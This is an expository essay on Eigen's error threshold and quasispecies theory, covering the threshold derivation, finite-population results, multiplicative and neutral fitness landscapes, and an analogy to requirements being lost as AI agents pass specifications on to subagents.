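# Eigen's error threshold and the longest specification that can survive copying

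## What does it mean for information to survive copying?

In evolutionary theory, the error threshold is the rate of copying errors beyond which natural selection can no longer preserve a genetic message. For a fixed error rate, the threshold sets a maximum length, beyond which selection cannot preserve the message. Manfred Eigen, a physical chemist in Göttingen, introduced the idea in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), a paper on how molecules could have begun to evolve before there were cells. Virologists later adopted the theory because many viruses make many errors when they copy themselves. Schuster's *Evolution on “realistic” fitness landscapes* describes its use in designing drugs that raise a virus's error rate further. The same arithmetic may also apply to a newer kind of copying, in which one AI program writes instructions for another.

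### Templates, errors and selection

A genetic message is a chain of chemical units. In RNA, a close relative of DNA and the molecule central to Eigen's theory, the units are four kinds of nucleotide, labelled A, U, G and C. An RNA chain can act as a template. Loose nucleotides line up along it, A opposite U and G opposite C, and join into a second chain. This chain is a negative of the first, so copying it reproduces the original.

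The process works the same way for any sequence. Eigen points out that this matters a great deal for evolution, because a chain with an error is still a template, and its descendants inherit the error, which is then called a mutation. Some proteins can assemble specific short chains, but a protein with an altered sequence does not usually make more proteins with the same alteration.

Selection also requires crowding. In a stirred tank of chains, fresh nucleotides flow in and an equal volume of the mixture flows out. The outflow removes the same fraction of every kind of chain, so those that multiply faster than average make up a growing share of the tank, while slower ones fail to replace their losses and dwindle. As the fast chains take over, the average rises, so a sequence that was once keeping up may start to decline. Without the outflow, every sequence that forms faster than it decays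 would keep increasing in number. Eigen is careful to say that real evolution need not have happened under these conditions, just as real steam engines need not run on the ideal cycle physicists use to analyse them.

Eigen uses a dice game to show how much difference selection makes. A player throws a twenty-sided die, with one face for each of the amino acids that make up proteins, and tries to fill 100 positions with one specified sequence. By luck alone, the player would almost never finish, because there are about 10^130 possible sequences. For comparison, all the oceans, turned into a thick soup of small proteins, would hold about 10^42 molecules. If the player instead keeps every position that is right and throws again only for the others, 1,900 throws are enough on average.

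In the game, though, a correct position stays correct, while every nucleotide in an RNA chain can be miscopied each time the chain is copied.

### How accurate is a copy?

Some definitions make the risk exact. A *symbol* is the smallest unit that a copying step can get right or wrong; in RNA it is one nucleotide. The *length*, L, is the number of symbols that must all be right for the message to count as intact. The *per-symbol fidelity*, q, is the probability that one symbol comes out right in one copying step, so the error rate is 1 − q. The *whole-copy fidelity*, Q, is the probability that a copy has no error at all. If errors strike the symbols independently, all L symbols have to pass the same test one after another, and

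Q = q^L.

Take a message of 100 symbols and a fidelity of 99% per symbol. The average number of errors per copy is L(1 − q) = 1. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Eigen plots this case for a chain of 100 digits, together with one of higher and one of lower fidelity:

| Per-symbol fidelity | Average errors in 100 symbols | Chance of a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
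| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |

Treating errors as independent is a simplification. In RNA, how well a nucleotide pairs is known to depend on its neighbours. If errors cluster, the same total number of errors falls on fewer copies, so the fraction of perfect copies is higher than q^L. In the extreme case, where each copy has either every symbol right or every symbol wrong, a per-symbol fidelity of 99% would make 99% of the copies perfect.

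Copying can also introduce an error in many more ways than it can reverse one. A chain of 100 nucleotides has 300 single-error variants, since each nucleotide could change into any of three others. To restore the original from one of these variants, the next copying step must change the wrong nucleotide into the right one of three alternatives and copy the other 99 correctly. At 99% fidelity per nucleotide, that happens about once in 800 copies. Eigen treats this accidental repair as usually negligible.

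The *master sequence* is the fittest version of the message, and the question is whether copying preserves it. It is always accompanied by what Eigen called a “comet tail” of error copies, which is replenished as the master sequence is miscopied. Biologists call the stable mixture of a master sequence and its mutants a *quasispecies*.

The *selective advantage*, σ, is how many times faster the master sequence multiplies than the average of all other versions. The master's rate includes every copy made from it, even flawed ones; Q is the share of those copies that are faithful. A *fitness landscape* assigns a rate of multiplication to every possible sequence. The image comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who pictured populations moving over a terrain until they reached a local summit. Schuster explains that the simplest landscape has a single peak, the master sequence, and all other sequences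 multiply at the same lower rate.

### Eigen's question

Modern cells use enzymes to copy their DNA, and other enzymes to check and repair the copy. Most enzymes are proteins, which cells build from instructions stored in nucleic acids. So before those instructions existed, copying had to rely on the attraction between A and U and between G and C alone. How long could a message be and still survive being copied this way?

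Eigen used chemical measurements to estimate the copying accuracy q. Several laboratories had found that a single pair of nucleotides binds too weakly to detect in water, but short stretches of pairs hold together because neighbouring pairs stack on one another. He estimated from the binding strengths of stretches of three and four nucleotides that q would hardly reach 0.99 on average, even under the best conditions. It was very likely well below that for A and U, and perhaps a little above it for G and C. He concluded that without enzymes only chains of up to about 30 to 100 nucleotides could reproduce reliably.

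At three nucleotides per amino acid, 100 nucleotides encode a protein of only 33 amino acids, while Eigen's example of a small natural protein subunit has 100 amino acids. This leads to the difficulty known as Eigen's paradox, that the message seems too short to encode the enzymes that would allow a longer one.

The estimate deserves some caution because Eigen inferred it from how strongly nucleotides bind, without counts of errors in actual copies. He noted that an exact value would need data on mismatches inside a paired stretch, which he did not have. He regarded his values as upper limits, since they assume that each nucleotide has time to settle into its best match and that all four kinds are equally plentiful. The length limit depends on the selective advantage as well as on q, so neither 100 symbols nor 37% is a fixed threshold.

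Evolution needs some copying errors to continue, because if a population copied perfectly, selection could act only on the sequences already present. Eigen argues that the best fidelity for further evolution is just high enough to preserve what selection has gained so far.

### Three things that “survive” can mean

So far “preserve” and “last” have covered different claims, and one can be true while another is false, even for the same 100 symbols.

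Survival can mean that one copy is perfect, which has probability Q, or 37% in the example. This meaning applies when every symbol is essential and there is only one copy to rely on. It covers a single act of copying, and a perfect copy is no more likely than the original was to be copied perfectly in turn.

A weaker claim is that most symbols are right on average. After one copying step, the expected share of right symbols is q, here 99%, whatever the message's length. In a message of 1,000 symbols, the average copy still has 990 right, but the chance of a perfect copy drops to about 1 in 23,000. Two observers of the same experiment could truthfully report that 99% of the message survived and that practically no copy was perfect. A good deal of disagreement about whether copying "works" may come only from using these different measures.

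Eigen's theory concerns a different kind of survival, in which a population keeps some perfect copies forever, though no particular chain has to last. In the example, 63% of the copies made from the master sequence are flawed in every round. Suppose a tank starts with only perfect chains, which have no advantage over flawed ones, and each round replaces every chain with one copy of it. About 37% of the chains are perfect after the first round and 13% after the second, and the share keeps falling. With a large enough advantage, the perfect chains multiply fast enough to replace those lost to copying errors and to the outflow, which removes perfect and flawed chains alike. Their share then settles at a steady level above zero. The error threshold is the point at which no such level exists any more.

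“For ever” comes with two conditions. The equations describe large populations, and Eigen warns that chance can upset their predictions when a sequence is present in only a few copies. The steady state also lasts only until a fitter mutant appears. Selection preserves whichever sequence is currently fittest, so it will then replace the old master sequence with the new one.

### From molecules to specifications

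A person gives an AI agent a long specification. An *agent* is a program built on a language model (a system trained to produce text) that carries out a task over many steps and can use tools, for instance to search files or run code. A *specification* is a written statement of what the task requires, treated as a list of *requirements*, each of which the finished work either meets or fails to meet. If the task is large, the agent may divide it and write briefs for *subagents*, which are agents that it starts and instructs. Subagents may brief others in turn. A *hop* is a step in which an agent receives a specification and writes the version that the next agent will receive.

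A firm might order billing software and list 100 requirements, one of which is to round the tax on each line of an invoice rather than on the total. If an agent's brief asks a subagent to "calculate tax correctly", it is consistent with what the firm wants, but the rounding requirement is lost. Another brief could reword the whole document and lose nothing. The symbol being copied is therefore the requirement, not the word, and L is the number of requirements that must all survive.

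If every requirement had a 99% chance of getting through a hop, and if losses were independent, a subagent would receive the complete list 37% of the time. Neither assumption can be taken for granted. An agent that skips a section of a document can lose ten requirements at once, and such clustered losses make complete copies more common than q^L suggests. An agent that knows something about invoices might also guess a missing rule and restore it, and there is no reason to think this is as rare as the one-in-800 repair of an RNA chain. Some omissions are not errors, because a subagent that designs the login page doesn't need the rounding rule. A computer can also pass on the original file unchanged, which no early replicator could do.

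The likeness between a genome and a specification is therefore a hypothesis to test against what agents do, and it could fail in either direction. Copying errors in evolution occasionally produce a better mutant, but the firm ordered particular software and is unlikely to want a different version, even an improved one. More importantly, a flawed RNA chain in Eigen's tank has to compete with intact ones that multiply faster, while a subagent usually receives one brief and works from it even if the rounding rule is missing. Unless something favours intact briefs over corrupted ones, a long chain of agents has the copying errors of Eigen's theory without the selection that keeps them in check among molecules.

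## How do accuracy, length and selective advantage set the threshold?

The chains in Eigen's tank can be divided into copies of the master sequence and everything else. Suppose that the fitness landscape has a single peak, a case that Eigen worked through in detail, as Berger and Cerf (2024) point out in *Survival of the flattest in the quasispecies model*. Suppose also that accidental repairs never happen. The only unknown is then the master's share of the tank, and school algebra is enough to find the threshold.

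### The balance between two classes

Let x be the master's share, so that everything else has the share 1 − x. In each round, every other chain makes one copy, while every master makes σ copies, of which a fraction Q are perfect. Per chain in the tank, the round yields σx copies of masters and 1 − x copies of the rest. Only σQx of these are masters again; the flawed copies join the other class. The new copies replace the old chains, and the outflow trims the population to its previous size. The master's new share is therefore

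x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x).

The denominator is the average rate of multiplication in the tank. When masters are very rare it is close to 1, and each round multiplies their share by σQ. If σQ is greater than 1, the share grows. But more masters mean a higher average, so the growth slows down, and it stops when the average has reached σQ. Setting x′ equal to x gives the share at which this happens:

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1).

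If σQ is 1 or less, no such balance exists above zero. The denominator is greater than 1 whenever any masters are present, so their share shrinks in every round. The error threshold is at σQ = 1.

A master makes σ copies in the time that another chain makes one, and it survives only if, on average, more than one of those copies is perfect. With a twofold advantage, more than half of the copies must be perfect. With a tenfold advantage, more than 10% is enough.

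Chains in a real tank also decay, and σ has to account for this. Eigen defines the *selective value* of a sequence as its copying rate times Q, the fraction of its copies that are faithful, minus its decay rate. Miscopying reduces only the first term. Suppose a master has a copying rate of 3 per hour and a decay rate of 1, and its rivals have a copying rate of 2 and the same decay rate. The rivals grow at a net rate of 1, so the master keeps up only while 3Q − 1 is at least 1. Q must therefore be at least two thirds, which makes the σ in the formula 1.5. The ratio of net growth rates under perfect copying, 2 to 1, would overstate it.

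### From fidelity to length

If errors are independent, Q is q^L, and the condition for survival becomes σq^L > 1. Taking natural logarithms and solving for L gives the longest message that selection can keep:

L_max = ln σ / (−ln q) ≈ ln σ / (1 − q).

The approximation holds when errors are rare. At 99% fidelity it is off by half a percent. The exact formula gives these lengths, in symbols:

| Per-symbol fidelity | σ = 1.1 | σ = 2 | σ = 10 | σ = 100 |
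|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 | 69 | 229 | 458 |
| 99.9% | 95 | 693 | 2,301 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 953 | 6,931 | 23,025 | 46,049 |

Within each column, a tenfold cut in errors increases the maximum length tenfold, whereas raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles it, because every added symbol multiplies the fraction of perfect copies by q. At 99% fidelity, 69 more symbols halve that fraction, so the master has to multiply twice as fast to compensate, and the next 69 require another doubling. To get from 229 symbols to 2,301 without improving the copying, the master's advantage would have to rise from ten to about ten billion.

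The logarithm only dampens the effect of large advantages, though. When σ is barely above 1, ln σ is close to σ − 1, so raising the advantage from 1% to 2% almost doubles the permissible length. Doubling such a small advantage therefore lengthens the message about as much as halving the error rate. At σ = 1 the formula gives a length of zero, and copying without selection needs separate treatment.

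The same condition requires the average number of errors per copy, L(1 − q), to stay below about ln σ, which is 0.7 for σ = 2, 2.3 for σ = 10 and 4.6 for σ = 100. Over a wide range of selective advantages, the limit is therefore around one error per copy, and the highest tolerable error rate, 1 − q, is around 1/L.

Eigen estimated that chains of 30 to 100 nucleotides could reproduce without enzymes. At 99% fidelity per nucleotide, which he thought hardly attainable, a chain of 30 needs a selective advantage above 1.35 and a chain of 100 needs one above 2.7. At 95%, the chain of 30 needs an advantage of about 4.7, and the chain of 100 would have to multiply about 170 times as fast as its competitors.

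### A message of 50 symbols

Take L = 50 and σ = 10, and let the error rate rise.

| Error rate per symbol | Perfect copies, Q | σQ | Master's share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 6.1 | 56% |
| 2% | 36% | 3.6 | 29% |
| 3% | 22% | 2.2 | 13% |
| 4% | 13% | 1.3 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.8 | none |

The threshold is an error rate of about 4.5%, where one copy in ten is perfect and the tenfold advantage only just compensates for the nine with errors.

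Between 3% and 4% error, the fraction of perfect copies drops by 40%, but the master's share drops by three quarters. The share depends on how far σQ exceeds 1, and near the threshold a modest loss of fidelity removes most of that excess, even though the quality of individual copies shows nothing unusual.

The equilibrium is also stable. At 2% error, a tank that begins with 1% masters has 3% after one round, then 9%, 18%, 25% and 28%, and settles at 29%. At 5% error, the share of masters shrinks toward zero even in a tank that begins with nothing else. It falls to 8% after one round, 3.5% after two and 2% after three, and eventually shrinks by about 23% per round.

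### The full quasispecies equation

The two-class version lumps an enormous variety of sequences together as "the rest". To keep them apart, let x_i be the share of sequence i and f_i its rate of multiplication, and let M_ij be the probability that a copy of sequence j turns out to be sequence i. One round then gives

x_i′ = Σ_j M_ij f_j x_j / Σ_j f_j x_j.

The numerator adds up all the ways of producing sequence i, including errors that happen to turn some other sequence into it. The denominator is the average rate of multiplication, as before. If sequences i and j differ at d positions, and a miscopied symbol is equally likely to become any of the other kinds, then

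M_ij = q^(L−d) × [(1 − q)/(κ − 1)]^d,

where κ is the number of kinds of symbol, four in RNA. With d = 0 this is just q^L. With d = 1 it is the chance of creating, or repairing, one particular single error.

Eigen's original equation uses continuous time and includes decay. Alves and Fontanari write it in the same notation of accuracy per symbol in *A population genetics approach to the quasispecies model*. Its differences from the round-by-round version matter little for what survives, because the same equations describe the equilibrium of both, as Berger and Cerf note.

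Tables of numbers make the equation easier to handle. Put the probabilities M_ij into a matrix M and the rates f_i along the diagonal of a matrix F, and call their product W. (In Schuster's terms, W is the value matrix.) At equilibrium a round of copying changes no sequence's share, which means that

Wx = λx.

An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor λ is its *eigenvalue*. W has many eigenvectors, but most contain negative entries and cannot be shares of a population. As long as every sequence can mutate into every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has all its entries positive. Vishnoi (2013) explains in *Making Evolution Rigorous* that the population converges to this eigenvector from any starting mixture. This leading eigenvector is the quasispecies, and its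 eigenvalue λ is the average rate at which the whole population multiplies, which was σQ in the two-class version.

W is difficult to work with because it has a row and a column for each of the roughly 10^30 RNA sequences of 50 nucleotides. On the single-peak landscape, the sequences can be grouped by number of errors into 51 classes, because all sequences with the same number of errors multiply equally fast and the master is equally likely to be copied into any of them. According to Schuster, his 1982 study with Swetina was the first to combine analysis with numerical computation while taking every sequence into account.

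The two-class version is only slightly inaccurate on this landscape. Berger and Cerf give an exact equation for λ that includes accidental repairs. Solving it for the 50-symbol RNA message raises the master's share at 4% error from 3.3% to 3.4%, and the correction is even smaller at 2% error.

The larger omission concerns the chains that are not masters, which make up most of the tank. Here too Berger and Cerf have an exact formula. The average number of wrong symbols per chain is

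L(1 − q)λ / (λ − ρ), with ρ = 1 − κ(1 − q)/(κ − 1).

For the 50-symbol message at 2% error, chains have an average of 1.4 wrong symbols, so a typical chain is nearly right even though seven in ten are flawed. At 4% error the average is 7.3. At the threshold, half a percentage point higher, it is 37.5, the same as in chains of random nucleotides, where each symbol has a one-in-four chance of being right. Most chains in a population can therefore keep most of the message until the error rate is just below the threshold, where the population loses the message entirely.

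A third simplification is that the landscape gives all mutants the same rate of multiplication. In a real population, some mutants multiply nearly as fast as the master and others cannot multiply at all. Their average rate then depends on which mutants are common, which changes with the error rate, so σ is not constant. Some landscapes have no threshold at all, and we cannot identify them from the derivation above.

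For a long time, even the single-peak result was unproven. Vishnoi writes that Eigen and his colleagues had argued for the threshold heuristically and that others had confirmed it by computer simulation. His theorem covers landscapes on which at most k sequences multiply faster than the rest, by a factor of at most c. It bounds the lowest error rate at which the equilibrium comes within a small distance ε of an even spread over all sequences. Up to constant factors, that rate lies between ln(c/ε)/L and ln(ckL/ε)/L, where L is the sequence length. The ratio between the two bounds grows slowly with L, so the theorem establishes the 1/L scale but not the threshold's exact value.

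Berger and Cerf locate the threshold for the single peak. They let the length grow without limit while the error rate falls, so that the average number of errors per copy approaches a constant, a. The master's share then tends to (σe^−a − 1)/(σ − 1) if a is less than ln σ, and to zero if a is greater. The fraction of perfect copies in that limit is e^−a, so this result agrees with the two-class formula, whose crude derivation is therefore exact in the limit of long messages.

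### Beyond the threshold

Past the threshold, the master still multiplies σ times faster than any other sequence, but it is too rare for this to matter. Copying errors spoil its descendants faster than it can replace them. In the equations, the population approaches a *uniform distribution*, in which all κ^L sequences are about equally common. The information is lost in the sense that someone who examined the tank could no longer tell which sequence was the fittest.

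Demetrius, Schuster and Sigmund (1984) argue in *Polynucleotide Evolution and Branching Processes* that a real population cannot be uniformly distributed over all sequences when there are vastly more possible sequences than molecules, since no sequence can be present as less than one molecule. They expect the population to keep changing as some sequences die out and mutation creates others.

Suppose that the 50-symbol message has dissolved at 5% error and the error rate then drops back to 2%. In an infinite population, the master would still be present at a share of about one in 10^30. Its share would multiply by 3.6 in each round, so it would be common again after some 50 rounds. A real tank would almost certainly contain no master. The sequence could then return only through chance mutation, which is so unlikely that the loss is final for practical purposes.

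The transition is less sharp for short messages. With five symbols of two kinds there are only 32 possible sequences, so even a random population is 3.1% masters. Copying errors also often restore the master, because flawed sequences are never far from it. If σ is 10, the two-class formula puts the threshold at an error rate of 37% per symbol and predicts that the master's share there is zero. Berger and Cerf's exact equation gives a share of 5.8% at that point, with no visible break in the curve. For 20 symbols of two kinds, the share at the threshold is 0.5%. Each added symbol multiplies the number of wrong sequences and makes an accidental return to the master less likely, so the curve gets closer to the sharp corner predicted by the two-class formula.

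Schuster likewise reports that the transition becomes sharper as chains get longer. Campos and Fontanari, in *Finite-size scaling of the error threshold transition in finite populations*, cite the result that the transition occupies a range of Q of order 1/L. Vishnoi reproduces a simulation for strings of 20 binary digits, where the change begins at an error rate of about 11%. The two-class formula gives 10.9% for a tenfold advantage.

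In the two-class formula, the transition is sharp but continuous, as the master's share falls to zero and meets the axis at an angle. The model in Alves and Fontanari's *A population genetics approach* has a jump instead. It pools the symbols of the whole population in each generation and draws new sequences from the pool, so offspring do not inherit a sequence as a unit. For ten binary symbols and a fiftyfold advantage, the message collapses abruptly at an error rate of 24%, whereas the two-class formula would allow 32%. Pooling presumably explains the difference, because it breaks up intact messages that accurate copying would have passed on whole.

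### Populations of limited size

So far the tank has been large enough for shares to follow the equations exactly. In a small tank, they also depend on chance. At 4% error, the 50-symbol message has an equilibrium share of 3.3%, or about 330 masters among 10,000 chains. Random losses make little difference to that many masters, but a tank of 100 chains would hold only about three, and one unlucky round can remove them all.

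A new master sequence can die out by chance in any tank, because it begins as a single molecule. Demetrius and his co-authors treat this with the theory of branching processes. In this theory, a line is certain to die out if each individual leaves on average one descendant or fewer, and has some chance of lasting forever if the average is higher. Suppose that only perfect copies count as descendants and that their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean σQ. Even below the error threshold, a lone master of the 50-symbol message then has about a 3% chance of dying out at 2% error, and about a 58% chance at 4% error.

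Researchers agree that small populations need more accurate copying, but they have disagreed about how much more. *A Finite Population Model of Molecular Evolution* (2012), by Dixit, Srivastava and Vishnoi, summarises the first well-known attempt to work this out, which Nowak and Schuster published in 1989. They modelled the number of chains as a process of single births and deaths, and predicted from simulations that the effect of population size on the threshold scales as 1/√N, where N is the number of chains. Alves and Fontanari, in *Error threshold in finite populations*, found instead that the accuracy required at the threshold rises in proportion to 1/N in large populations.

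The two laws differ considerably. Dixit and his colleagues estimate the effective population size of HIV at roughly a thousand to a million. Over that range, 1/√N falls from 3% to 0.1%, while 1/N falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%. These figures give only the scale of the correction, since each model multiplies them by its own constants, but an experimenter could usually ignore the correction under the 1/N law.

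Campos and Fontanari doubt that such results are precise enough to compare. They object that Nowak and Schuster's model does not reproduce the equilibrium of Eigen's equations as its population becomes infinite. They also note that there is no generally accepted definition of the threshold for a finite population. The lack of a definition seems to me the more serious obstacle to settling the exponent.

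 Two laws for the same correction can both be right if they measure different things.

Cerf, in *Critical population and error threshold on the sharp peak landscape for the Wright-Fisher model* (2012), avoids the problem by asking what happens in a limit where it has a clear answer. The Wright–Fisher model is the two-class rule with dice. To form each new generation of N chains, it draws N parents at random, with a master σ times as likely to come up as any other chain, and then copies every symbol with the usual chance of error. Cerf lets both N and L grow without limit, holds the average number of errors per copy at a, and keeps the ratio N/L fixed. He proves that there are only two outcomes. Either the master's share tends to zero, or it tends to (σe^−a − 1)/(σ − 1), the same value as in an infinite population. Which of them occurs depends on whether

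(N/L) × ψ(a) is smaller or greater than ln κ.

The function ψ(a) measures how strongly selection maintains the master sequence. It is positive when a is below ln σ and zero otherwise, so no population, however large, can overcome Eigen's threshold. Below the threshold, the population must also exceed a critical size that grows in proportion to the length of the message.

The condition can be understood as comparing two waiting times. The first is how long it takes for chance to remove every master from a finite population, which grows exponentially with N, roughly as e^(Nψ). The second is how long the population then drifts before it produces the master again, which is on the order of κ^L generations. The master is almost always present if the first time is much longer than the second, and almost always absent if it is much shorter.

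A rough estimate for the 50-symbol message starts with a 2% error rate, at which masters hold 29% of the tank and provide 81% of the next generation's parents. The chance that none of N draws picks a master is 0.19^N, so all masters are lost in a single generation about once every 5.2^N generations. This waiting time exceeds the 4^50 generations of blind search only if N is at least about 42. At 4% error, the same reasoning gives about 235. Both figures are lower bounds, because masters can also dwindle over several generations, and Cerf's ψ uses the most likely of all routes to loss.

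In Cerf's 2012 companion paper on the Moran model, where chains replace one another one at a time rather than a generation at a time, the requirement simplifies to N/L ≥ ln κ / ln σ when errors are very rare. For 50 nucleotides, this means 30 chains if σ is 10 and 100 chains if σ is 2, both small numbers for a test tube. The requirement applies over unlimited time, in which even a search of 4^50 generations eventually succeeds. A population below the critical size may keep its master for a long while, but once it loses the last copy, it will spend nearly all of its remaining time without one.

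## Does every fitness landscape have an error threshold?

The length limit ln σ / (1 − q) depends on σ staying the same as the message gets longer. On the single-peak landscape, a perfect message might multiply ten times as fast as its mutants whether it has 50 symbols or 5,000. The longer message has a hundred times as many symbols that could be miscopied, but its selective advantage is no larger. On other landscapes the advantage grows with length, and some of these have no threshold.

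### When every symbol carries its own advantage

On a *multiplicative landscape*, each wrong symbol multiplies a chain's replication rate by the same factor, 1 − s. If s is 10%, a chain with one error replicates at 90% of the master's rate, one with two errors at 81%, and one with ten at 35%. Because these factors multiply and errors occur independently, the equilibrium can be solved separately for each position, as *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* shows.

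Take one position, let p be the share of chains that have the right symbol there, and write u for the error rate 1 − q. If accidental repairs never happen, one round of copying gives

p′ = p(1 − u) / (1 − s(1 − p)).

The numerator counts right symbols that come through copying intact. The denominator is the average rate, which the wrong symbols lower by s(1 − p). The share stops changing when the denominator equals 1 − u, and therefore

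p = 1 − u/s.

Selection maintains each symbol as long as s, the fitness lost per wrong symbol, is greater than u, the error rate per symbol. In an infinite population, this is true at any length L. If each wrong symbol reduces fitness by 10% and the error rate is 1%, 90% of the symbols are right however long the chain is. The share of perfect chains is (1 − u/s)^L, which falls from 0.5% for 50 symbols to about one in 10^46 for 1,000.

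The condition s > u looks like a new threshold, one for each symbol. Jain and Krug (2006), in *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, point out that it is an artefact of ignoring repairs. Near the supposed threshold a large share of symbols are wrong, so copying errors often turn a wrong symbol back into the right one. The exact solution for symbols of two kinds, with s at 10%, has no break in it:

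| Error rate per symbol | Right symbols, ignoring repairs | Right symbols, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 91% |
| 2% | 80% | 84% |
| 5% | 50% | 70% |
| 10% | 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 54% |

Pure chance would make 50% of the symbols right, and the exact share falls gradually toward that level. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) plots the same smooth decline in a related model, in which mutations occur independently of copying.

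Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, uses the multiplicative landscape as a counterexample to what he calls the lore of the error catastrophe. He measures the information in a population, in bits, by how far its mixture of sequences departs from the uniform mixture that copying errors would produce without selection. On this landscape the total is the information at one position times L, so a message twice as long holds twice as much. For a message of 10,000 symbols with a 1% error rate, where each wrong symbol reduces fitness by 10%, his formula gives about 5,600 bits. At 10% error it gives 290 bits, too little per position for any one to be reliable. On a single peak, the 10,000-symbol message at 1% error would need a selective advantage of more than 10^43 to persist.

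The two results are closely related. Suppose a perfect message multiplies σ times as fast as one with every symbol wrong, however long the message is. Each of the L symbols then contributes an advantage s of about ln σ / L. Putting this into the condition s > u gives L < ln σ / u, which is Eigen's limit. In the exact solution, accuracy again falls gradually, with about 62% of two-kind symbols still right at that length and 56% at twice the length, but the fall occurs on the same scale of length. The limit comes from spreading a fixed advantage over more symbols, and it disappears only if each added symbol brings an advantage of its own.

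A specification could have either kind of fitness landscape. The landscape for billing software has a single peak if the software is worthless unless it meets all 100 requirements, and is closer to multiplicative if each requirement met adds some value.

### Slopes that level off

Fitness rarely keeps falling indefinitely as errors accumulate, and the threshold returns if a multiplicative landscape levels off. Jain and Krug consider a landscape on which every chain multiplies at or above a fixed minimum rate, however many errors it has. If the master multiplies σ times as fast as that minimum, the threshold for long messages is at an error rate of ln σ / L, the same as on the single-peak landscape.

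Copying errors push a population on a slope downhill until its average replication rate is about e^(−uL) times the master's, according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*. Once that average is as low as the rate on the plain, chains near the peak have no advantage over the far more numerous sequences around it, and the population drifts away from the peak.

Jain and Krug also show that if the ratio of the best sequence's rate to the worst's is finite, the master sequence is lost at an error rate of at most ln(best rate / worst rate) / L, where L is the sequence length. This bound ignores repairs and holds for long messages. If the ratio does not grow with L, the bound falls as 1/L, as in Eigen's model. On the multiplicative landscape the ratio grows exponentially with L, so the bound does not shrink as L grows.

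In a family of landscapes between these cases, a chain with d errors multiplies at (1 − s)^(d^α) times the master's rate. Setting the exponent α to 1 gives the multiplicative landscape. Each further error does less harm than the one before if α is below 1 (*positive epistasis*) and more harm if α is above 1 (*negative epistasis*), though some authors swap the two names. Jain and Krug report a threshold only for α below 1, at an error rate of about −ln(1 − s) × L^(α−1).

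For α = ½ and s = 10%, this threshold is about 1.05% for 100 symbols and 0.105% for 10,000, so a message a hundred times as long needs copying only ten times as accurate. The single peak is the extreme case of positive epistasis, since the first error does all the damage. When fitness falls most steeply near the peak, selection against further errors weakens as errors accumulate, so an error rate high enough to drive the population off the peak keeps driving it away. If fitness instead falls more steeply further out, selection strengthens until it stops the accumulation. Consistent with this, Alves and Fontanari found in their pooled-symbol model that broad peaks withstand more errors than sharp ones and that peaks which do not flatten out enough have no threshold.

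Semenov, Bratus and Novozhilov (2014), in *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices*, argue that the inverse relation between length and tolerable error rate is not a general fact. They prove that lowering the rates of some sequences can never raise the average rate of the population. From this they conclude that if a landscape has a threshold, Eigen's formula, with σ taken from the master's best competitor, demands at least as much accuracy as the master really needs. They then propose an estimate for any landscape with symbols of two kinds. For long messages it amounts to a threshold error rate of

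ln(best rate / average rate of all possible sequences) / L.

The estimate is a conjecture, but Semenov and his colleagues checked it numerically on the family just described, with s at 20% and α between 0.01 and 0.2. It matched the visible bend in the population's average rate far better than Eigen's formula did. For 1,000 symbols and α = 0.2, it gives a threshold of 0.077%, compared with 0.022% from Eigen's formula. For 10,000 symbols it gives 0.012%, so a message ten times as long requires copying only about six times as accurate.

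This is still Eigen's formula in a sense, with a σ that grows with length. It can't be used to tell whether a threshold exists, because it gives an error rate of s/2 at every length for the multiplicative landscape, even though nothing abrupt happens at that rate.

None of this shows which fitness landscape real messages have. *Random matrices and localization in the quasispecies theory* (2011) suggests that the most realistic landscape is probably rugged, with a random rate for each sequence, but notes that most analytical results concern the single peak.

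### Errors that do no harm

Some errors change a symbol without changing what the message does. Many RNA sequences, for example, fold into the same shape. If only the shape affects how fast a chain multiplies, these sequences are equally fit, and mutations between them are *neutral*. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* describes how the sequences for a common shape form a *neutral network*, linked by small steps and extending through the whole space of sequences.

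Suppose that a fraction ν of all errors are neutral, and that this holds for every sequence on the network. An error then spoils a given symbol with probability (1 − q)(1 − ν), and the longest chain whose shape selection can keep has a length of about

L_max ≈ ln σ / ((1 − q)(1 − ν)).

If half of all errors are neutral, the maximum length at 99% fidelity and a tenfold advantage doubles from 229 symbols to about 460. But the limit on the number of symbols that matter, L(1 − ν), is still ln σ / (1 − q), so the longer chain carries no more essential content.

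The sequence and its function now have separate thresholds. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Optimization* gives an example in which the population kept its shape up to an error rate of about 10%, while the threshold for the sequence was approximately zero. No single sequence on the network multiplies faster than its neighbours, so selection does not preserve any one of them. A biologist who compared only the sequences would see steady change and might conclude that the population was losing its information, even though the function remained intact.

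Chains that tolerate errors can also outcompete chains that multiply faster. Suppose a landscape has two peaks. Chains on the steep peak multiply ten times as fast as the surrounding sequences, but any error takes them off the peak. Chains on the flat peak multiply five times as fast, and half of their errors are neutral. With an average of a errors per copy, the steep peak sustains a growth rate of 10e^(−a) and the flat one 5e^(−a/2). The steep peak wins as long as a is below 1.39. Above that the flat peak wins, although without competition the steep one could survive until a reached 2.3.

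Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, calls this effect *survival of the flattest*. He describes a study by Comas and colleagues on digital organisms (self-copying computer programs). At high error rates, the flatter strain reliably displaced the faster one, even in populations of only 250. When he wrote, no experiment had shown the effect unequivocally in RNA viruses. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* reinterprets the error threshold as the same effect, in which the mutants around a single peak form one enormous flat region and outcompete the peak at high error rates.

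### Does death remove the threshold?

On the single-peak landscape, every sequence other than the master, however garbled, competes with it. Wilke objected that many real mutants are lethal and cannot compete. If errors pushed a population toward lethal sequences, a few survivors would always remain at the peak. Citing a proof by Wagner and Krall, he claimed that an error threshold can exist only if no genotype is lethal, and concluded that viruses cannot have one in Eigen's sense.

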